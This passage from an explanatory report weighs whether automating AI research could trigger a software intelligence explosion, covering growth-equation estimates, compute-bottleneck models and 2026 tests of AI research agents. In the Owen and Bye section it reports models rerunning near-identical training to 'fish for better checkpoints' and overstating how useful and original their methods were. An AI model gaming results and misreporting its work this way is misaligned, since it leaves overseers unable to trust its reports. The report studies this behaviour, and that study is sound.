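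| Reinforcement learning (amount of training data needed) | 1.6 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Four of the five estimates of r are above 1, but they are very uncertain. For computer vision, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. Chess, the only field below 1, has one of the better records because developers have updated the chess program Stockfish frequently since 2013, which let Erdil and colleagues track its strength over time. They count a gain of about 99 rating points as one doubling of efficiency. For the fields with less data, they had to start from prior assumptions about r and revise them using a few measurements.

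Even decades of data may not be enough to identify what drives progress. Erdil and colleagues fitted the growth equation to 67 years of US data and found an r of about 0.25. But productivity and research effort had risen almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 observations were only about as informative as three for estimating λ and β separately. The fit could not exclude a λ of zero, which would mean that extra researchers had no effect, so these data alone do not show that research drove US productivity.

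AI has the same problem, because efficiency and research effort have both grown roughly exponentially. The data may be enough to estimate r reasonably well, but not λ and β separately. The difference between λ and β determines how much faster each doubling is than the last, so a forecaster could not work out how sharp the acceleration would be from r alone, even with a reliable estimate above 1.

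Forethought adjusts the historical estimates in both directions. It raises them by up to a factor of two because post-training gains and methods that make models run faster multiply the savings in training compute, and by perhaps another factor of two because better software also gives AI new capabilities, which measures of efficiency don't include. The adjusted estimate of r is roughly 1 to 4.

It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, because a software-only loop has a fixed stock of chips. Past researchers could run more experiments every year and pick the easiest improvements at each new scale of compute before moving on to the next. Without new scales to move to, the remaining improvements could get harder to find much more quickly. The adjustment factors are judgements, and the final range covers both a loop that fades quickly and one that accelerates strongly.

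Replacing the older figure of 3 times a year with Epoch AI's guess of 10 would roughly double an estimate of r. Applying this correction on top of Forethought's adjustments would count some gains from post-training twice, because the guess of 10 already includes them.

### Weak data and a stretched model

The usual measures of research effort can make r too high or too low. Residual connections, which carry information past the layers of a network, came to language models from computer vision. A count of language researchers misses the work behind such ideas. Erdil and colleagues also point out that a narrow measure tends to grow faster than a broad one when a field is new, because it starts from a lower base. A narrow count can therefore overstate the growth in effort and make r too low. A count of researchers that ignores the growth of experiment compute makes r too high, because it credits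 the researchers with progress that the extra chips helped to produce.

The growth equation may also fail in a takeoff. Economists designed it for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but the number of AI researchers could grow a thousandfold in a few years. Taken literally, the equation allows any amount of progress in five minutes if enough researchers work at once. In practice, experiments take time to run and some discoveries depend on earlier ones, which would set a minimum time for each doubling. Progress could still accelerate until doublings took close to that minimum, so this objection is a stronger reason to expect a limit on the speed of a takeoff than to expect no takeoff at all.

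Another difficulty is that the equation includes the number of researchers but not their ability. If a researcher who is twice as able achieves more than two ordinary ones, the equation understates how much improvements in AI would increase research effort. But if progress is measured by intelligence instead of efficiency, it has probably been slower in the past, which would lower r. There is little evidence on how to convert between the two measures.

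Estimates of r also come mostly from human research, and AI research may run into diminishing returns sooner. Cunningham and colleagues report a test by METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, so more inference compute for the same agents would add little. This was only one task, and a more capable model might find improvements that these agents missed.

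### Where the 15 and 9 per cent come from

Cunningham and colleagues combine several of these uncertain figures to test whether AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration. They measure research effort as an average of human researchers, experiment compute and inference compute, weighting each by its share of R&D spending on the assumption that companies divide their budgets efficiently. Companies do not publish these shares, but the weights make no difference if all three inputs grow at the same rate. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so they assume that research effort triples every year. With efficiency also tripling, r is ln 3 divided by ln 3, or 1.

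The threshold also depends on how much a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises with each doubling of efficiency. In Epoch AI's data, each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect. With r at 1, the threshold is then a rise in research productivity of about 15 per cent per ECI point, using continuously compounded growth. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

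The assumption that efficiency and compute have the same effect is questionable. It holds if algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale, but Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest they do not. Cunningham and colleagues accept this criticism but still consider the link between efficiency and capability one of the better-measured parts of the calculation.

The threshold also depends heavily on how fast efficiency has grown. Keeping their other assumptions, the different estimates give these results:

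| Growth in efficiency per year | r | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.7 | 23% |
| 3 times (Ho and colleagues, rounded) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (cited by Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (Epoch AI's best guess) | 2.1 | 7% |

The estimated actual gain is 9 per cent per point, which is above the last of these thresholds and below the others. Cunningham and colleagues calculate it by spreading the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave no uplift when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, at a time when studies disagreed about whether AI helped programmers.

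The staff figure appeared in Anthropic's report on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4 per cent a point. Even if the fourfold gain is real, by the rough rule Kwa uses it would multiply the pace of research by only about 2.1, or 5 per cent a point. Either correction puts the estimate below all four thresholds in the table.

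Acceleration is therefore not yet self-sustaining if the staff survey overstated the uplift by as much as these corrections imply. If the survey was accurate and efficiency grows tenfold a year, the same calculation implies that acceleration is already self-sustaining. Neither result settles what will happen later, because the gain per point is probably rising.

OpenAI's hundredfold increase in coding inference over six months could change the result in either direction. The calculation leaves out this increase because inference was probably still a small part of R&D spending. If inference averaged 5 per cent of spending over those months, research effort would have grown about 37 per cent faster than the calculation assumes. Unless efficiency also grew faster, r would fall from 1 to about 0.7 and the threshold would rise to about 21 per cent. But OpenAI would have had little reason to use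 so much more inference unless newer models were contributing far more to its research, in which case the gain per point would also be higher than the 9 per cent average.

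## How far a shortage of computing power limits the speed-up

Even if AI did all the thinking in AI research, its ideas would still need testing. A training method that looks sound on paper may fail in practice, and researchers usually find out by training models with it, which takes chips. Millions of AI researchers sharing the chips that a few thousand people use today would soon have far more ideas than they could test. As the easy improvements ran out, they would also need more experiments to find each new one. This is probably the strongest argument for moderate acceleration, because it applies however many excellent AI researchers the models of rapid acceleration assume. Cunningham and colleagues put compute first in their list of evidence against acceleration.

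In the most extreme version, labour doesn't matter. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, replace researchers with experiment compute in Jones's equation, partly because this is plausible and partly because it simplifies the mathematics. With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers then add nothing, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find. The software-only loop rests on the opposite assumption, that only labour matters. Economists use a formula with both inputs to cover the cases in between.

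### A ceiling on the speed-up

The formula is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function:

F = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

F is research effort, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, each set to 1 at today's level. The weight α (alpha) sets how much compute matters today, and the substitution parameter ρ (rho) sets how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, extra labour can fully make up for a shortage of compute. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), the same form as the rough rule that Kwa applied to Anthropic. If ρ is below zero, research needs both inputs, and the scarcer one limits progress.

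A negative ρ puts a ceiling on research effort. As L grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero. With unlimited labour the second term disappears, which leaves:

F = α^(1/ρ) × K

With equal weights (α = 0.5), today's chips (K = 1) and a ρ of −0.4, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), or 5.7. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out this argument in order to dispute it. The −0.4 comes from a 2014 study of US manufacturing by the economists Oberfield and Raval, which Epoch AI had used to argue that a software-only loop would soon stall. If it applied to AI research, adding more or smarter AI researchers could not make software progress more than about six times faster. Economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, so the ceiling could be anywhere from about 2 to about 100.

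The formula gives these speed-ups with equal weights and a fixed stock of chips:

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 2.9 | 13 | 46 | 102 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

With ten times the labour, research speeds up by a factor of 2.4 if ρ is −0.4 and 3.2 if ρ is 0. Measurements of today's AI companies could easily miss a difference that small, even though the speed-up has a low ceiling if ρ is −0.4 and no ceiling if ρ is 0.

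The ceiling also depends on α, the weight on compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that compute takes about two thirds of research spending at AI companies. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, α is about two thirds too, and the ceiling falls from 5.7 to 2.8 when ρ is −0.4 and from 32 to 7.6 when ρ is −0.2. Duplicated work would lower it further, since the pace of progress in the table doubles whenever research effort doubles.

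### What happens at the ceiling

The ceiling is proportional to compute, K, so it stays fixed only while compute does. Doubling the number of chips would double the ceiling, so investment in chips would keep raising it.

With no new chips, progress would slow to below the ceiling, because research effort would stop growing while ideas kept getting harder to find. Suppose efficiency has been doubling every eight months when unlimited AI labour arrives all at once, with ρ at −0.4, λ at 1 and β at 0.5. The next doubling takes about six weeks, and each one after that takes 1.41 times as long as the last. The first five doublings take about 16 months in total, so efficiency rises 32-fold in the time in which it would otherwise have risen fourfold. The sixth doubling takes eight months again, and each later one takes longer than doublings did before the AI researchers arrived.

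Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when explosive growth is possible with a fixed stock of chips. If ρ is above zero, r must exceed 1, as before. If ρ is exactly zero, r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1. If ρ is below zero, growth can explode only if ideas get easier to find as efficiency rises. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

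Even with a ρ of zero, the condition is hard to meet. Ho and Whitfill's compute share of two thirds leaves labour with a weight of one third, which divides all their estimates of r by three and brings them below 1. A software-only loop would then fade even without a ceiling. Forethought's earlier report made a similar but smaller correction, halving its range for r.

### Evidence from four AI companies

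Estimates from manufacturing may not apply to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu looked at what AI companies buy. Compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute can easily replace researchers, companies should buy so much more of it that its share of their spending rises. If research requires both, the share spent on researchers should rise instead.

Their data cover OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024, with fewer than 30 yearly observations. They compared compute per employee with the ratio of wages to compute prices. For each 1 per cent rise in this ratio, compute per employee rose by about 2.58 per cent. This number is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). It gives a ρ of about 0.6, which implies no ceiling.

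Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which the input that matters is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. They measured this by dividing research compute by training compute. Training runs have grown so much that the cost of one such experiment has risen faster than wages, yet companies have devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as if labour could not replace it. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments. Even two standard errors above the estimate, using the wider errors that allow for doubtful data, ρ would be only about −0.36 and the ceiling about 7 with equal weights.

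Data from the same companies and years thus support both an unlimited speed-up and no speed-up. Whitfill and Wu see points in favour of each version. The first has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the calculation should not have changed the answer.

The data are also weak. Staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. There were no yearly figures for research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of training compute, a ratio that the news site The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, the results would not be affected. If it changed, both results could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong, because assuming a constant ratio implies that the number of large experiments never changed.

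The first result is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, σ drops from 2.58 to 0.89. They call the two results qualitatively similar, but the drop moves ρ from 0.6 to about −0.12, which restores a ceiling on the speed-up, though a high one of roughly 300 times.

Whitfill and Wu later joined Cunningham and colleagues in a 2026 paper that calls these findings inconclusive. It proposes an experiment in which companies give their teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compare the results. This would be expensive, though the test could use AI labour in place of human labour. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice as much of both. Few modellers have addressed this uncertainty in the meantime. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence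 Explosion* (2026), for example, omits experiment compute and studies only how AI labour replaces human labour.

### Better researchers

One of Forethought's objections to the economists' figures is that they come from conditions very unlike a takeoff. In the studies, labour per unit of capital typically varied by about a factor of two, while a takeoff could multiply AI labour by many thousands. Studies of longer periods also find values of ρ closer to zero, perhaps because businesses eventually reorganise to use whatever they have in abundance. A factory may need decades to do this, but fast AI researchers might reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

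The studies also count workers without regard to their ability. A better researcher can learn more from the same chips by choosing more informative experiments, stopping failed ones early and making code more efficient. *TasteVal* (2026) measures this kind of skill as a saving in experiment compute. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee. The median guess was six times faster. If ρ were −0.4, this change alone would reach the ceiling, and adding a million more researchers of the same quality, or making them all think a hundred times faster, would not speed up progress any further. Either the guess is much too high or ρ is closer to zero. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but Forethought also considers any ceiling below 10 implausible, after talking to AI researchers about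 what they could do with abundant labour.

With today's AI agents, poor experiments can limit research more than a lack of chips. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), OpenAI's Codex agent repeated eight research projects on much faster chips. An automated reviewer gave the resulting papers an average score of 4.26, compared with 4.51 for the papers produced on the slower chips. This is weak evidence about a takeoff, since chips would matter more to agents that could use them well.

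*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) approaches the ceiling through a thought experiment. Three imaginary companies have the same total amount of compute but very different amounts of labour:

| Company | Researchers | Ability | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | Median at a leading AI company | 1 week |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | Similar to leading AI companies today | 1 year |
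| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | World's best | 50 years |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times faster than people and so do 50 years of work in one. Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should speed up progress by a similar factor. The post estimates that factor at 10 or more, with a best guess of 20. With equal weights, a speed-up of 20 requires a ρ above −0.23.

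The comparison assumes that today's balance between labour and compute is nothing special, but one reply to the post points out that researchers have adapted their methods to it. SlowCorp would do badly if someone created it tomorrow, but an industry that had always had few researchers and abundant chips would have automated more of its experiments and lost less. If so, the comparison overstates how much progress depends on labour.

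### The historical argument

Ryan Greenblatt responds that the balance between computing power and researchers has already changed enormously. According to *Slow corporations*, the compute used for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet appeared, and 2025. The number of researchers grew far less. If research needed the two inputs in roughly fixed proportions, one of them should have become almost worthless at some point.

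Suppose compute per researcher has risen 10,000-fold since 2012, and compute and researchers matter equally today. With a ρ of −0.4, chips would have been so scarce in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by only 1.5 per cent. This is hard to believe of a period in which a few research groups transformed the field. A strongly negative ρ also implies that companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on chips as chips got cheaper, but Whitfill and Wu found the opposite.

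But the argument works only if the scarce input is compute, which has risen ten-million-fold. Forethought thinks the number of experiments at close to the largest scale has fallen considerably, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. If those experiments are the scarce input, the ratio of labour to that input has changed much less than the ratio of labour to compute, and a ρ of −0.4 no longer conflicts with the historical record.

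Forethought replies that if large experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed over the past decade as those experiments became scarcer, and it did not. This counts against the most extreme version of the argument, in which researchers contribute nothing without more large experiments. It is weaker evidence against a ρ of −0.4, since a growing workforce could have offset a modest decline in large experiments, and some innovations helped only because training runs kept growing.

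### Whether experiments can shrink

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed both for experiments and for running AI researchers. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. In Forethought's view, this undermines the original argument, which depends on one essential input staying fixed.

If both inputs double whenever efficiency doubles, research effort doubles too, whatever the value of ρ, so there is no ceiling. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is again that r exceeds 1.

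Better algorithms do not increase the number of experiments a company can run at the largest scale. Whitfill and Wu point out that a better algorithm raises the effective size of the experiment and of the final training run by the same factor. If a company's chips can run ten experiments at a tenth of the size of its final run, they could still run only ten at that relative size after efficiency doubled. Whether experiments can shrink therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from models far smaller than the ones they want to build.

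In an interview quoted in the discussion of *Slow corporations*, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas describes testing ideas at progressively larger scales, because changes that help small models can hurt large ones. One commenter, who does not work at a leading company, guesses that developers usually test a new training method with at least 1% of the final run's compute. Some methods may also have been impossible to discover with small models. Another commenter doubts that any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2 could have led to reasoning models, because models that small are too weak to show whether the method works.

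On the other side, researchers can already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, as Chan and colleagues note, and more research could improve these predictions. Old discoveries also remain useful. Developers still use the transformer, which appeared when training runs were tiny by today's standards. But Whitfill and Wu show that learning from smaller experiments doesn't change the conditions for an explosion if the advantage stays constant. To remove the ceiling, each generation of AI researchers would have to learn as much from smaller experiments as the last one did from larger ones.

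A company could also choose to build smaller models. The discussion of *Slow corporations* considers a company that plans for a final training run of about 10^25 operations, around a thousandth of what it might otherwise be able to run within five years. The company would give up the equivalent of just over four years of algorithmic progress, but it could run many experiments at nearly full scale. This would be worthwhile if research at the smaller scale were fast enough and the resulting methods still worked when the company returned to larger models.

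Some improvements may not need large experiments, and Forethought considers this one of its most important objections to the ceiling. Its examples include better tools and prompts for finished models, and models that generate their own training data. A takeoff would need only one route that avoids the shortage of compute, but that route would have to offer enough room for improvement to sustain the takeoff by itself.

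### Which values of ρ rule out a takeoff

If experiments do not come to need less computing power, any ρ below zero eventually ends self-sustaining acceleration, well before research effort reaches the ceiling. With equal weights, a 1 per cent rise in labour initially raises research effort by half a per cent, so r must exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. As labour grows, each further increase helps less, so the required r rises. Acceleration stops once labour has grown by a factor of (r − 1)^(1/|ρ|), where |ρ| is ρ without its minus sign. The following table shows how many times labour can double before then. Its values of r are for research effort as a whole, before correcting for a fixed stock of chips.

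| ρ | r = 2 or less | r = 3 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| −0.4 | 0 | 2.5 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 10 | 16 |

At −0.4 or below, a shortage of compute rules out an open-ended takeoff for any r up to 4, the top of Forethought's range. Between −0.2 and zero, which Forethought considers most likely, acceleration could continue through many doublings if r is high. Forethought concludes that a shortage of compute probably wouldn't stop a software-only takeoff early on but could well stop it later.

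These doublings include the extra labour that arrives when AI first takes over research. Suppose full automation multiplies labour by 1,000 at once, or about ten doublings, and that r is 3 and λ is 1. If ρ is −0.2, acceleration is already over, and progress slows from a new peak of ten times the old pace. If efficiency had been doubling every eight months, the next ten doublings would take about 16 months instead of almost seven years. If ρ is −0.4, they would take nearly five years. A ceiling can therefore prevent self-sustaining acceleration and still allow years of software progress in little more than one year. Progress this fast may run into other limits, such as how well researchers can divide up the work. Trammell (2026) says in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that earlier models left out this limit.

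If better algorithms do reduce the computing power each experiment needs, ρ matters much less. Suppose each doubling of efficiency lets a company run 1.41 times as many useful experiments, which is half a doubling. With any negative ρ, experiments eventually become the scarcer input, and research effort grows half as fast as efficiency. Acceleration then continues as long as r exceeds 2, even if ρ is −1.2. That threshold falls to 1 if the number of experiments doubles along with efficiency. Research effort again has a ceiling if the number of experiments does not grow at all.

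A compute shortage would rule out an open-ended software-only takeoff if ρ is well below zero and useful experiments must stay nearly as large as the largest training runs. Neither condition has been established. Chan and colleagues conclude that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow, but that nobody yet knows whether they do. Forethought gave a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

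## What happens while AI can do only part of the research

A shortage of chips would limit how fast research could go even at a company whose AI did all of it. At every company today, people still do part of the research, and the tasks left to them also limit its speed.

### The slowest remaining task

Suppose a research project takes a team 50 weeks. AI then learns to do 80 per cent of the work instantly, while the other 20 per cent still takes people as long as before. The project now takes 10 weeks, so research goes five times faster. Better AI cannot speed it up further unless it takes over some of the remaining 20 per cent. If AI does a share s of the work instantly, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to 1 ÷ (1 − s).

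| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up if AI is ten times faster than people | Speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | No limit |

If AI does 80 per cent of the work ten times faster than people, research speeds up by a factor of 3.6. Making that AI infinitely fast raises the factor to 5. Keeping the AI at ten times human speed but having it do 95 per cent of the work raises the factor to 6.9.

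The economist Charles Jones, whose growth equation underlies most models of AI R&D, calls the remaining tasks "weak links" in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). A process that needs all its tasks can go only as fast as the slowest one allows. Automation makes a task cheap and abundant, so improving it further matters less, and the tasks that people still do matter more. Jones therefore expects AI to raise economic growth more gradually than its abilities alone would suggest.

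The limit no longer applies if research can do without the slow tasks. If AI could run a hundred crude experiments in place of one that a person chose well, research would no longer have to wait for that person's judgment, though the experiments would use a lot of chips.

The limit on the speed-up also disappears if the human share of the work keeps shrinking, because each halving of that share doubles the possible speed-up. Suppose AI does its part instantly, and every doubling of algorithmic efficiency also halves the human share. Research labour then doubles whenever efficiency doubles, just as it would if AI did everything, and acceleration sustains itself if r is above 1. If halving the human share takes two doublings of efficiency, r must be above 2. If the human share stops shrinking at 5 per cent, research can never go more than 20 times faster, whatever the value of r.

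### Growth spurts

A similar limit applies when AI can improve only one of the algorithms a system depends on. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which stalls once that algorithm is no longer the constraint.

A period of acceleration can end early. Suppose that training a model takes 100 units of compute, of which 90 go to a process that AI can improve and 10 to one that it cannot. Suppose also that λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, so that r would be 1.6 if AI could improve everything. Under the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive, overall efficiency accelerates until AI has cut the first process from 90 units to 50. Total compute is then 60 units, so efficiency has risen by a factor of only 1.67. Efficiency then keeps rising at a falling rate, and it can never exceed ten times its starting value.

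Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making finished models run faster, and least where it takes many, as in designing new architectures. Most of the past gains that Gundlach and colleagues estimated came from two major ideas, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule. AI that could only tune existing designs would be limited to the kind of work that produced the small remainder.

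### Narrow and broad capability

The software-only loop needs only narrow capability (skill at finding better algorithms), rather than the broad capability that the rest of the economy pays for. Cunningham and colleagues think this sharp distinction is a simplification, and that a narrow acceleration would probably extend to other work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming.

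High scores on benchmarks do not guarantee broad capability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, met its standard for an employee.

Narrow progress could still turn into broad progress. An AI that only optimises algorithms might discover one that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use, which would help with almost any job. But finding major new algorithms may take broad skills, such as a sense of which questions are worth asking. In that case, narrow capability would not be enough even for the software-only loop, and would produce a growth spurt at most.

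### Lambert's case that research is too messy

Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open language model Tülu 3, made the argument for missing skills in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025). He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research becomes 100 times faster within a few years. Research could speed up that much, he argued, only if writing code and using chips efficiently were all that held it back. In his experience, researchers spend much of their effort looking through data and building intuitions, and they sometimes start an expensive training run on little more than a feeling.

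Lambert expected AI to get very good at trial and error against narrow signals, such as a benchmark score. He thought this would make models a bit better but would not lead anyone to the kind of idea behind GPT-3 or the first reasoning models. In one case he cited, from Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. He called this a lucky find because nobody had been aiming for it.

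He also doubted that companies would give AI researchers billions of dollars' worth of compute. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in coding inference suggests that companies are now willing to give them much more than before. His main point, about intuition and messy problems, is harder to settle from what companies report, but several groups tested parts of it in 2026.

### Designing experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn built *TasteVal* to measure how well an AI chooses experiments and interprets the results once someone else has set the problem. Its eight tasks include selecting training text, fine-tuning models and predicting human preferences, so they cover some of the data work that Lambert had in mind. To separate judgment from programming skill, the AI being tested describes each experiment in words, and a second AI, the same in every run, writes the code and runs it on a single chip. Each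 attempt gets 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt at each task is the standard.

The score is a compute multiplier, so an AI that needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, scored 2.3 (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

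The quality of the final results has not accelerated in the same way, doubling about every 14.6 months over the whole period. The two trends can differ because late improvements take many hours to find, so a run that finishes slightly ahead of the expert may have passed the expert's final score long before it ended. A takeoff would require AI to get well past the point where human experts stop, and the slower trend is probably the better guide to that.

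*TasteVal* also looked for originality. An AI with access to the literature classified 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that was new to the field. About 1,600 more experiments from the best runs also contained none. But the human experts did no better. Of their submissions, 72 per cent combined known components, 20 per cent followed an existing recipe, and 8 per cent modified a known component. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something, so this result does not show that AI lacks an ability the experts have.

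A stronger objection is that every task comes with a reliable score, the kind of narrow signal that Lambert expected AI to handle well. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore repeated four tasks without telling the models how the scoring worked. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. Even if the drops are real, the recent trend would make up for them in three or four months. Both multipliers also fell by similar proportions, so there is no sign that judgment improves more slowly when the goal is vague.

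### Carrying out a whole project

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the AI also had to come up with the idea. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one by as much as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) did. SDPO is a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the SDPO paper. Each received 3,000 hours of chip time, 75 times the allowance in TasteVal, and no internet access.

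GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's gain, or 35 per cent if one ignores how much its method slowed training, apparently by copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In their write-ups, both models overstated how useful and original their methods were. If people have to check every result for such problems, the checking will offset some of the work that AI saves them.

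Two newer models did not fully match the SDPO paper, even though they had probably seen it in training. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks. The comparison is demanding, since SDPO is a success that its inventors thought worth publishing. Most human researchers with the same chips and instructions might also have failed to match it. The test also covers only one invention.

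In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research questions where no single score measures success. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked each paper's authors to review what the agent wrote. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect changes in the data fed to a certain kind of model. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional chip time. On a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers gave the agents' papers a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

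The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents failed because of poor judgment. They began with hypotheses much like the authors' own, then dropped them after small and unconvincing tests. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats but kept the design. GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes when it worked on one of the two questions with different software.

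Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had already answered the question in their own way and knew that an AI had written the work. Still, the result shows that near-expert skill at designing experiments to improve a known score was not enough for an open question, which *TasteVal* alone could not show. Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 on *TasteVal*, close to the best human experts. Kirgis and colleagues add that nobody outside the companies knows how much of the work on leading models is answering open questions and how much is improving known scores.

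### Choosing what to work on

Two further studies tested how well AI chooses between ideas. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and asked for small experiments that would show whether a new direction was worth pursuing. Another AI attempted every experiment, including those the proposing model had ranked last, and three AI auditors judged the results. Of 415 proposals, 194 were sound, valuable and new, and 73 of those also went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way.

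The agents were worse at picking out their best proposals. Their top choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than taking the first experiment the agent wrote down. Weak judgment makes a shortage of compute worse, because a company without enough chips to run every proposal has to rely on the ranking.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent agreement, and another human researcher would agree an estimated 77 per cent of the time.

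It is not yet clear whether judgment is a lasting limit. AI's ability to design experiments for a given problem, the part of judgment that researchers have measured over several years, has improved quickly and now exceeds that of the experts in the test. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude models from 2025 beat human researchers half of the time and a model from April 2026 beat them 64 per cent of the time. For choosing questions, recognising a dead end and knowing when the evidence is good enough, there are mostly single measurements of 2026 models, which show a weakness but not whether it is shrinking.

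A lasting limit would show up as a skill that stayed flat while models otherwise improved, and none of the tests found one. Developers may also be able to train the missing skills. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the AI reviewer that the agents consulted rejected every draft and raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. If AI can recognise poor research before it can produce good research, developers could use its verdicts as a training signal. But the study covered only two papers, both of them bad, so it doesn't show whether the reviewer would have accepted a good one. Better evidence may also be slow to arrive. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

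### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

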